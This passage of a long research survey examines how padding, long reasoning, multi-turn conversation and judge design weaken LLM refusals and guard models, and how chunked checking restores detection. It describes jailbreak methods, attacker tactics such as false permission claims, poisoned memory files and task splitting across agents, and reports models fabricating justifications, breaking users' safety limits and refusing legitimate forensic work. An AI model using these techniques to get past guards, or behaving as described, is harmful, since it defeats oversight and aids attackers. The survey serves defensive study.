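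GPT-4.1-nano, by contrast, refused more. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third, but its score on harmless tasks also halved, so the extra refusals explain only part of the loss. It refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, but performed even worse.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of these refusals were unrelated to safety training. If the shop's assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help with that" after 200,000 random tokens, it may be following the rule about the codeword, or it may have failed to find a question it could answer.

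An agent can also refuse too late. Some refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool, and on Grok 4 Fast these late refusals made up a growing share as the padding got longer. The same attempt can therefore have both a harm score and a refusal.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest case of distraction in this study. As the context grew to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often, scored slightly higher on harmful tasks and kept most of its ability.

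### Why the two studies disagree

Padding after the task reduced GPT-4.1-nano's and Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful tasks faster than padding before it. In Shah and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a request followed by long text was the most dangerous arrangement. GPT-4.1-nano scored higher on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction than when it was related Wikipedia articles. Its scores were lower still with random tokens and lowest with descriptions of other tasks.

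The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Shah and colleagues | Hadeliya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Write one reply | Use several tools, often in a set order |
| Main kind of padding | Prose on the subject of the request | Random tokens |
| Length | 20,000 tokens in the position test | Up to 200,000 tokens |
| Models | Three small open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast |
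| Measure of harm | Whether the reply fulfils the request | Share of the task completed |

The kind of task is probably the most important difference. A model can write a harmful paragraph from a rough idea of the request, but an agent has to follow exact instructions through several steps, so anything that makes it lose track of the request also makes it fail the task. Putting the request far from the reply may weaken refusal in both settings, but the agent loses so much ability that its harm score falls anyway.

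The extreme lengths and random tokens would add to this loss of ability. Even Shah and colleagues' results reversed when a model lost too much ability, as happened with Mistral on long texts and with Qwen when the request was in the middle.

This explanation doesn't account for the refusal rates, which moved in opposite directions on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast under the same padding. Those models had different safety training and started from very different rates. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed the models through different providers, whose safety filters could have affected the results. A fairer comparison would test the same models on a writing task and an agent task, with identical padding at every length.

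### Reasoning as the distraction

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text takes up space in the context like any other, so it can make the request a smaller share of the whole.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, first ran a pilot on the open model s1-32B with 100 HarmBench requests. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. Longer reasoning may not explain all of the last increase, because the added instruction might itself make a model more compliant.

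In the full attack, the model first has to work through a long, harmless puzzle, sometimes for more than five minutes. Zhao and colleagues compared it with three earlier attacks on reasoning models, which they ran themselves:

| Model | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 25% | 65% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 60% | 66% | 61% |
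| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% | 11% | 5% |

These were leading commercial models in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the targets. An attacking model revised each prompt based on whether the target had refused and how long it had reasoned, so the rates reflect repeated attempts.

They also can't show how much the length of the reasoning contributed, because the attack disguises the request as part of the puzzle. It is as if the customer gave the shop's assistant a logic puzzle about five gardeners and their passwords, and the last line of the solution required the real codeword. The assistant might reveal the codeword because it had reasoned for five minutes, or because it never recognised the last line as a request for it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test the same disguise with a puzzle that takes seconds to solve.

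Results on GPT-5-mini give some reason to doubt that length is the main cause. Its interface lets the caller set the model's reasoning effort. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 72% of the time with minimal effort, 76% with low effort and 68% with high effort. These rates differ by at most four requests and show no trend. If longer reasoning weakened refusal by itself, high effort should have been the most vulnerable setting. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting may not correspond closely to the length of the reasoning. Still, raising the effort did not reliably protect the model.

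### Three tests inside Qwen3-14B

Zhao and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers, to find out why the attack works. They call their explanation "refusal dilution".

They first found a refusal direction, using the method of Arditi and colleagues from the first section. Two tests showed that this direction controls refusal in the model. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

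A refusal direction may be a less complete measure of refusal in other models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed refusal directions from four open reasoning models. Compliance increased, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%.

Zhao and colleagues then measured the signal along this direction after 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the same puzzle. They kept the request fixed and shortened the reasoning by cutting out its middle. As the reasoning grew longer, the signal weakened for harmful requests, especially in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern over a shorter range.

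This is the study's best evidence that length matters, because the disguise can't explain a change between two versions of the same prompt. But longer reasoning also put more distance between the request and the point of measurement, so the result could come from dilution, distance or both. The study also measured only the signal, not whether each fall in it was large enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

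The second test looked at attention. For reasoning of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, they calculated:

attention ratio = attention on the harmful request ÷ attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt

The ratio fell about 17%, from 0.190 to 0.158. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for dilution, but simple dilution would not change the ratio between the weights on the request and the puzzle. Extra reasoning increases the denominator in the attention formula, which reduces both weights by the same factor.

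A falling ratio means that attention scores shifted from the request toward the puzzle, which longer text alone doesn't explain. Working on the puzzle may have increased the model's attention to it. Position might also play a part, since the request comes after the puzzle in the prompt and could lose the advantage of being closer to the text being generated as that text grows.

For the third test, the researchers disabled the attention heads whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads. Disabling heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than disabling those in later layers. The paper's text describes selecting 60 heads, but its charts show the effect of disabling six.

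Disabling the heads shows that they help produce the refusal signal, but not that the attack succeeds by weakening them, because a model could depend on these heads and still fail to refuse for a different reason. The missing experiment is to restore the heads' attention to the request during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses again.

### What the reasoning is about

Reasoning can also protect a model, so the effect of reasoning can't depend on length alone. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) shifted the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. The model then complied with 39% of 100 harmful requests when they kept its original reasoning, and 70% when they deleted it. However, the model normally refuses all 100 requests, so the reasoning they kept had already led to a refusal.

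When the model wrote new reasoning under the same activation shift, it complied 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the shift but kept that reasoning, the model still complied 48% of the time. Text in the chain of thought can therefore support either compliance or refusal.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the same model's reasoning often determined whether it would refuse. They selected requests that the model sometimes agreed to and sometimes didn't, depending on its reasoning. For one of these, an opening that described someone asking for help led to refusal in all 15 attempts, while a similar opening in which the model set out to answer the question itself led to nearly full compliance. In the shop example, the first opening would be "A customer is asking for the codeword" and the second would be "I need to work out the codeword".

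This suggests another explanation for the puzzle attack. A model that starts by reasoning about a puzzle might skip the opening sentence that would otherwise identify what the user wants. If so, a short puzzle could work nearly as well as a long one.

More reasoning about the request itself has had mixed effects. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited how long DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes could reason. On one set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded steadily less often as the limit fell from 1,024 tokens, and least often with no reasoning. On a set of more elaborate jailbreaks, the limit made little difference until almost no reasoning was left.

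Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found the opposite on GPT-oss-120b, which gave safer replies when it reasoned more. They hid the parts of a harmful request in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. The share of safe replies rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about safety rules before answering, which may be why extra reasoning helps.

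Disguising a harmful request also affects whether models refuse it. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused harmful requests with reasoning switched off and with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. They sent the requests plainly and in three altered forms. FlipAttack scrambles the text, PAP rewrites it persuasively, and ArtPrompt draws key words with keyboard characters.

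| Form of request | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | GLM4.6, no reasoning | GLM4.6, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Reasoning barely affected the refusal of plain requests but weakened the refusal of altered ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the reasoning competes with the original request for the model's attention. But dilution should affect plain requests as well. Reasoning may instead help the model decode a scrambled request, so that it can now answer something it previously couldn't read. Refusal fell most for FlipAttack, which needs decoding, and less for PAP, which doesn't. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent loss of safety comes from the model's greater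 ability to understand altered requests.

### Separating length, distance and lost ability

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) separates these causes more cleanly, although it concerns a rule in the context instead of a trained refusal. The study gave agents a safety limit, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After some harmless conversation, the user returned to the task. The history was either short or long, and the user either repeated the limit or didn't. The study used 103 scenarios, with five runs of each.

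The table shows how often the agent completed the task but broke the limit:

| Model | Short history, limit repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, limit repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

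GPT-5.5 did no worse with a long history when the limit appeared again near the end. Repeating one sentence hardly changes its share of a long text, so distance explains this result better than dilution does. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, often broke the limit even when the user had just repeated it, and with a long history it completed few tasks safely whether or not the user repeated it. Its failures look more like a general loss of ability.

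The codeword rule is of the same kind. After 200 questions about plants, the shop's assistant might give out the codeword even though no one is attacking it, because the instruction is so far back in the conversation.

*LongGuard* (2026) tested guard models by repeating the harmful request as the text grew, so that its share of the text stayed constant. An experimenter could use the same control to test trained refusals. If refusals still weakened, dilution couldn't be the cause. Putting a harmless request in the same position would show whether the model can still find and carry out what the user asks.

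### Results on newer models

Fu and colleagues ran a test similar to the one in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* on 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They placed each of 100 harmful requests, in its original wording, at a random point in the text of unrelated books. At the end, they used a neutral question to tell the model to use what it had read. They counted a reply as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request, so partial help counted as safe.

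With no added text, every reply was safe. With 64,000 tokens of added text, an average of 95% were safe. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude 4.5 models stayed at 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 96%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% with 16,000 tokens and 55% with 64,000. Long unrelated text had little effect on most of these models when the request was plain. The test didn't use related text or put the request first, the two conditions that helped the 2025 attack most.

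Some of the safe replies may have come from models that missed the request. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests in the same way, its accuracy fell from 95% with no added text to 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. Over the same range, its safety score on harmful requests stayed at 99% or higher.

Adding long text lowered the share of safe replies more when the harmful request was also hard to recognise. Fu and colleagues split each harmful request into parts, none of which stated the whole request. On average, 55% of replies were safe with no added text, and 42% were safe with 64,000 tokens of it. This drop of 13 points compares with 5 points for a plain request. Splitting the request still had a larger effect than adding the text.

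GPT-oss-20b put together harmless requests, split in the same way as the harmful ones, at least 95% of the time at every length, so lost ability can't explain its drop in safety. With the most complicated kind of split, its accuracy on harmless requests stayed at 100% while its safety score on harmful ones fell from 86% to 40%.

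## How exposed deployed systems are, and what the success rates measure

Most of the experiments described so far tested models through local software or an API. A finished product can be harder to attack than the model inside it, because the company may screen messages and replies. It can also be easier to attack if it saves notes between sessions.

In July 2026, Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering each conversation around the models' safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the highest rate in a Cisco study from May, which covered many other subjects, so it probably isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

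### Cisco's rates for 15 closed models

The May study, Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, for example by adopting a persona, rewording a refused request or splitting it into parts.

| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several turns |
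|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Four other Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, had multi-turn rates between 12.97% and 16.20%, and none exceeded 3.64% on single prompts. The small versions of GPT-5.4 had multi-turn rates of about 12%, half the full model's rate.

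Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks much better over several turns than on single prompts, which would be odd if conversation always weakened refusal. A likely explanation is that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. Many of the single prompts used tricks such as impersonation, and the study does not describe matching them to the conversations request by request. The gap between the single-turn and multi-turn results therefore mixes the effects of conversation and of different test material.

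The two Grok configurations make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the reasoning setting. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn success rate, so reasoning protected this model overall, although a long puzzle can turn reasoning into a distraction in other models.

Of the five strategies that Conley and Chang compared, gradual escalation, which Crescendo uses, had the lowest success rate across all models (20.04%), and role-play had the highest (29.89%). Success rates varied much more between models, by at least 79 percentage points for every strategy.

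Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Cisco's team had also chosen some prompts because they were likely to succeed, and the study did not recheck the labels marking each attack as a success or failure. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the study's margins of error.

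Cisco concludes that companies need protection outside the model, and it sells such protection. The rates show how widely models differed in May 2026, but they don't measure how likely a customer is to break a particular company's chatbot.

### What attackers did when nobody was testing

According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, studied prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed from their own computers. The attackers mostly used closed models, and their coding assistants included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

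Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports that many attackers simply claimed to own the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. The models often accepted these claims, a plain form of context poisoning, without further checks. The publication describes no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

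In one case, an attacker with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model asked about the target before building the tool. It began to object later, when the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already supplied the basic functions. A test that scored only the last reply would count this conversation as a refusal.

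In another case, the model described a mass email as "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had not signed up with the sender. The operator falsely replied that the recipients were former users of the site. The model accepted this and made up an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise, which made the claim look better supported.

Some attackers wrote false approval into memory or configuration files so that it would carry over to new sessions. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fraud operator who had a model treat every target as pre-approved. This is a real case of the saved-memory problem described earlier, but storing the false statement was easy here because the attacker controlled the files.

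Attackers also split risky work across several sessions and files. This works because no session contains the whole plan, whereas Crescendo relies on a growing history. An attack toolkit called Hephaestus went further by dividing the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective, and describing tasks with neutral verbs. A filter that reads a complete conversation can still miss the purpose if the rest of the plan is in another conversation.

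The study shows that simple claims of permission can work on deployed products, but it doesn't provide a success rate. Its sample consists of attackers who left their logs exposed, and a project that ended early because of a refusal may have left less to find. After a refusal, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

Distrusting every claim of permission would also hinder people doing legitimate security work, who make the same claims. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty". During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model Hugging Face was using refused to analyse forensic data.

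### Long conversations with no attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to bypass them. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

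An attack success rate can't measure whether replies become less safe as an ordinary conversation gets longer, because nobody is attacking the model. A better test would put the same message at the fifth turn and the two-hundredth turn of ordinary conversations and compare how often the reply is safe.

The closest measurements are two 2026 tests from the previous section. In one, GPT-5.5 broke a user's safety limit more often after a long harmless conversation, unless the user repeated the limit. In the other, GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models never fully complied with a plain harmful request accompanied by long text from unrelated books. On this evidence, models are more likely to stop following a rule stated early in the conversation than to abandon a trained refusal.

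Neither test resembles months of personal conversation with a chatbot. In the research described earlier, emotional conversations moved three open models away from their usual assistant persona, but text from a book may not have that effect. A model that handles long documents safely could therefore still have the problem OpenAI described.

### How the judge changes the result

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for stock refusals, and 2.7% when another model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing.

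In many replies, the model misinterpreted the task instead of refusing it. On Vicuna 7B, 31 of the 50 replies selected for review just translated the request back into English. In the shop, a customer might ask in Zulu for the codeword and receive the English sentence "What is the staff codeword?", which contains no apology but doesn't reveal the codeword.

Even a judge that is right equally often on two models can make one look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula:

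expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

Suppose two shop assistants each reveal the codeword in half of all conversations. For the first, the judge flags 76% of the conversations with a leak (its TPR) and 16% of those without one (its FPR). For the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both assistants, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, a difference that comes entirely from the judge.

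### Requests that are too easy

Questions that a model has no reason to refuse can inflate a jailbreak's success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

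With no attack, the models in that comparison answered between 31% and 52% of the requests. Those answers count toward an attack's success rate unless the study subtracts them or removes the harmless requests. Selecting requests that have already worked against other models can also raise the success rate.

A strict definition of success can understate how often a model gives harmful replies. If only a complete answer counts, a reply that gives most of a dangerous procedure is counted as a failed attack. A success rate of 5% could then leave out a larger number of partly harmful replies.

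### The jailbreak tax

An answer can also look useful and be wrong. This is hard to check on dangerous topics, since few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school mathematics or biology questions through system prompts or fine-tuning, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

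jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics questions right. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request, reduced accuracy by up to 91% in relative terms, which would leave it at about 8%. Telling the model in its system prompt to answer after all caused no such drop, so the model could still do the mathematics.

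Many-shot jailbreaking preserved most of the model's accuracy, possibly because it leaves the final question unchanged, whereas rewriting a question can lose or distort details. But when a system prompt banned the biology questions, it got past the refusal less than 20% of the time. Jailbreaks with high success rates did not consistently cause either small or large losses in accuracy.

The researchers also tested refusals that came from a model's own training. They reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which led Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse most of them. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26% compared with similar problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns. The loss of accuracy was not consistently smaller in larger Llama models.

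These models date from 2024, and the study did not test Crescendo or long padding. Padding also leaves the request unchanged, but it can still reduce a model's ability, as it did in the earlier agent tests.

### Whether several turns beat several attempts

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker more chances to get a harmful reply, because each turn can produce one and many test procedures also allow retries and fresh starts. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that these extra chances account for most of the advantage over single-message attacks, and that multi-turn attacks succeed about as often as repeated single-message attacks.

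The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success gives a baseline if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the shop's assistant gives out the codeword in 10% of new conversations. The chance of getting it at least once in ten conversations is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A ten-turn attack that succeeds 65% of the time is therefore no better than asking once in each of ten new conversations.

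This baseline is too high if some requests are harder than others. Suppose a tester wants ten staff secrets, and the assistant reveals each of five secrets in 20% of attempts but never reveals the other five. The average success rate per attempt is still 10%, but after ten attempts at each secret, the tester can expect to have only about 45% of the secrets.

The same effect appears in the 2024 Crescendo experiments, where PAIR succeeded on GPT-4 in 40% of attempts on average. By the formula, 99% of tasks should have had at least one success in ten attempts, but only 76% did. Researchers therefore need to run the repeated attempts instead of calculating the result from the average rate.

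Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model. None succeeded when they sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times without changing it, at least one attempt succeeded for 50% of the requests according to their stricter judge, and for about 42% according to an informal human review.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from the earlier comparison to the same Llama model 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in that comparison reached 88%, although with a different judge. Chouldechova's team used a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually random, and some of the requests were harmless. The result still shows that repeating a request can be nearly as effective as a strong jailbreak.

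The number of replies an attack gets can also explain large apparent differences between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 replies, any of which could count as a success, while the second had one.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) supports the objection more directly. It trained an attacking model to get past another agent's safeguards, either in one message or over up to three turns. Success rates in training peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker had a larger token budget but still settled on prompts of about 70 tokens. Three turns may be too few to show the effect of a longer history.

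*MT-JailBench* tested how much five multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets and judges. It first gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. It then limited all of them to ten exchanges, with no restarts, and finally also required three judges to agree. These are the results on GPT-5 for 159 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Original settings | Ten exchanges | Ten exchanges, three judges agree |
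|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack succeeded much less often with fewer exchanges, while Foot-In-The-Door's success rate depended mainly on a lenient judge. Crescendo rose from last place to second. Its original rate had looked low partly because the other attacks had more opportunities or more lenient judges.

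The results also suggest that the number of attempts doesn't fully explain success. With the same budget, success rates fell substantially when other attacks' methods of writing messages replaced Crescendo's. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the model's replies, which may be why they did best. However, all five attacks use conversations, so the comparison can't show whether a conversation works better than the same number of separate messages.

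*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that identical content could have different outcomes depending on the input's structure. The escalation experiments described earlier kept the number of preliminary questions fixed, so extra attempts can't explain escalation's clear advantage on Llama 3.

Extra attempts probably explain much of the difference between published single-message and multi-turn success rates, though the conversation itself also raises the rate on at least some models. To measure the conversation's effect, a study would have to test both kinds of attack with the same requests, judge and number of model replies, starting a new conversation for each single message. The prefilling study described earlier had a control of this kind.

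## Detecting a poisoned or padded conversation

Companies often check conversations with a guard model. If it labels a message or reply "unsafe", the software can withhold the reply or end the conversation. Most guard models are language models trained on short examples, so the padding that weakens a chatbot's refusals can weaken the guard model too.

### Guard models on long text

*LongGuard* measured this on 13 guard models. Two have both a strict and a loose setting, so the results list 15 guards. The researchers took short passages that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe and hid each one in neutral Wikipedia text, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words.

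The main measure was unsafe recall, the share of unsafe passages that a guard labels unsafe. Safe recall is the share of safe passages that it labels safe. These are the results for six of the guards:

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% |
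| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 95.3% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% |

Across all 15 guards, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest texts, while safe recall fell by about one point. Long text mostly makes guards miss harmful content. At the longest length, ShieldGemma labelled every passage safe, which gave it perfect safe recall but meant it caught no unsafe passages.

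WildGuard also did badly at the longest length because about 40% of its outputs there were not valid verdicts, and the researchers counted those as errors whatever the right answer was. A company could treat an invalid verdict as a warning, so WildGuard might do somewhat better in practice than in the table.

### Dilution or length

Adding filler lengthens a text and reduces the unsafe passage's share of it. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a control in which they lengthened the text only by repeating the unsafe passage, so all of it was unsafe.

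| Text around the unsafe passage | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| More copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

These averages use only the strict settings. Length alone cost about 18 points, so dilution appears to account for most of the loss.

But the copies also put unsafe text at the beginning and end of the input, where guards detect it best. With Wikipedia filler at 16,384 words, unsafe recall on user prompts was about 31 points higher when the passage was at either end than when it was further in, even though it made up the same share of the text. Position may therefore cause some of the loss attributed to dilution on the basis of this control.

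The subject of the filler mattered less, though guards caught about 2 to 4 points more unsafe passages when the filler was on the same subject as the passage. Shah and colleagues found that related text weakened a chatbot's refusals more than random web-page code did, so the more effective padding may also make unsafe text slightly easier for a guard to catch.

### From attention to score to verdict

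The researchers then examined attention in six of the guards. A guard reaches its verdict at the last token of its input, so they measured how strongly that token attended to the unsafe passage. The longest texts were 128 times as long as the shortest, but this attention fell by a factor of only 3 to 5. It would have fallen far more if the guards had spread their attention evenly over the text.

The next step is the score. Before writing its verdict, a guard gives each possible word a score:

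margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

If a guard's scores are 6 for "unsafe" and 4 for "safe", the margin is 2 and the verdict is "unsafe". If padding changes the scores to 5 and 5.5, the margin is −0.5 and the verdict becomes "safe". The average margin shrank in all six guards as the filler grew, and in several guards the margins for many of the unsafe passages fell below zero. When copies of the passage replaced the filler, neither the attention nor the margin generally declined.

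After the researchers controlled for length, attention still correlated with margin (partial correlation 0.65), and margin with recall (0.83). To test whether one step causes the next, they hid everything except the unsafe passage, and recall on long texts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed the guards an equal amount of filler instead, with no unsafe passage, the guards still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Some of the guards' correct verdicts on long texts may therefore be accidental.

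In another test, the researchers multiplied the attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of attention heads best at picking it out. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads did not improve it. The selected heads contribute to the verdict, but boosting them recovered only a small part of the recall the guards had lost.

### Checking the text in chunks

The simplest remedy is to split the text into chunks and run the guard on each one. If any chunk gets the label "unsafe", so does the whole text. The number of chunks is:

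N = L ÷ W, rounded up

Here L is the length of the text and W is the length of a chunk, both in words. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word text. Splitting the longer text into 128 chunks of 256 words brings the passage back to 39% of its chunk, unless a boundary cuts through it. Because the chunks don't overlap, a boundary would cut through a randomly placed passage about 39% of the time, but the larger piece would still make up at least about a fifth of its chunk.

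In the version that the researchers recommend, the guard reads the whole text first, and an "unsafe" verdict stands. Otherwise, the software looks up the best chunk size for that length and type of text. These are the averages for six guards:

| Test | Measure | Guard alone | With chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages hidden in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | Unsafe recall | 73.6% | 100.0% |
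| Harmful requests in long related text | Unsafe recall | 65.0% | 81.3% |

F1 combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Chunking suits many-shot jailbreaks because a guard can recognize an inherently harmful invented exchange without seeing the rest of the conversation. However, the last two tests contain only attacks, so a guard that labelled everything unsafe would also score 100%.

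Many-shot jailbreaks can also disrupt the guard model meant to detect them. YuFeng-XGuard at first caught only 10.6% of them, because the examples in the prompt disrupted its output and 88.1% of its answers were not valid verdicts. Splitting the prompt into chunks raised its recall to 100%.

With chunking, the guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as usual on the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many on the longest. The benefit varied by guard. Over five tests, Nvidia's NemotronGuard V3 gained an average of 40 points, while PolyGuard, already fairly robust, gained nothing.

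### How false alarms add up

The more chunks a guard checks, the more likely it is to flag a harmless text by mistake. If mistakes on different chunks are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1% per chunk, the chance of at least one false alarm in 128 chunks is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 12,700.

The researchers measured the actual rate with 256-word chunks. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the rate for a single chunk:

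| Length in words | Chunks | Measured false alarms | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 20.8% | 45.9% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 27.8% | 91.4% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 45.4% | Over 99.9% |

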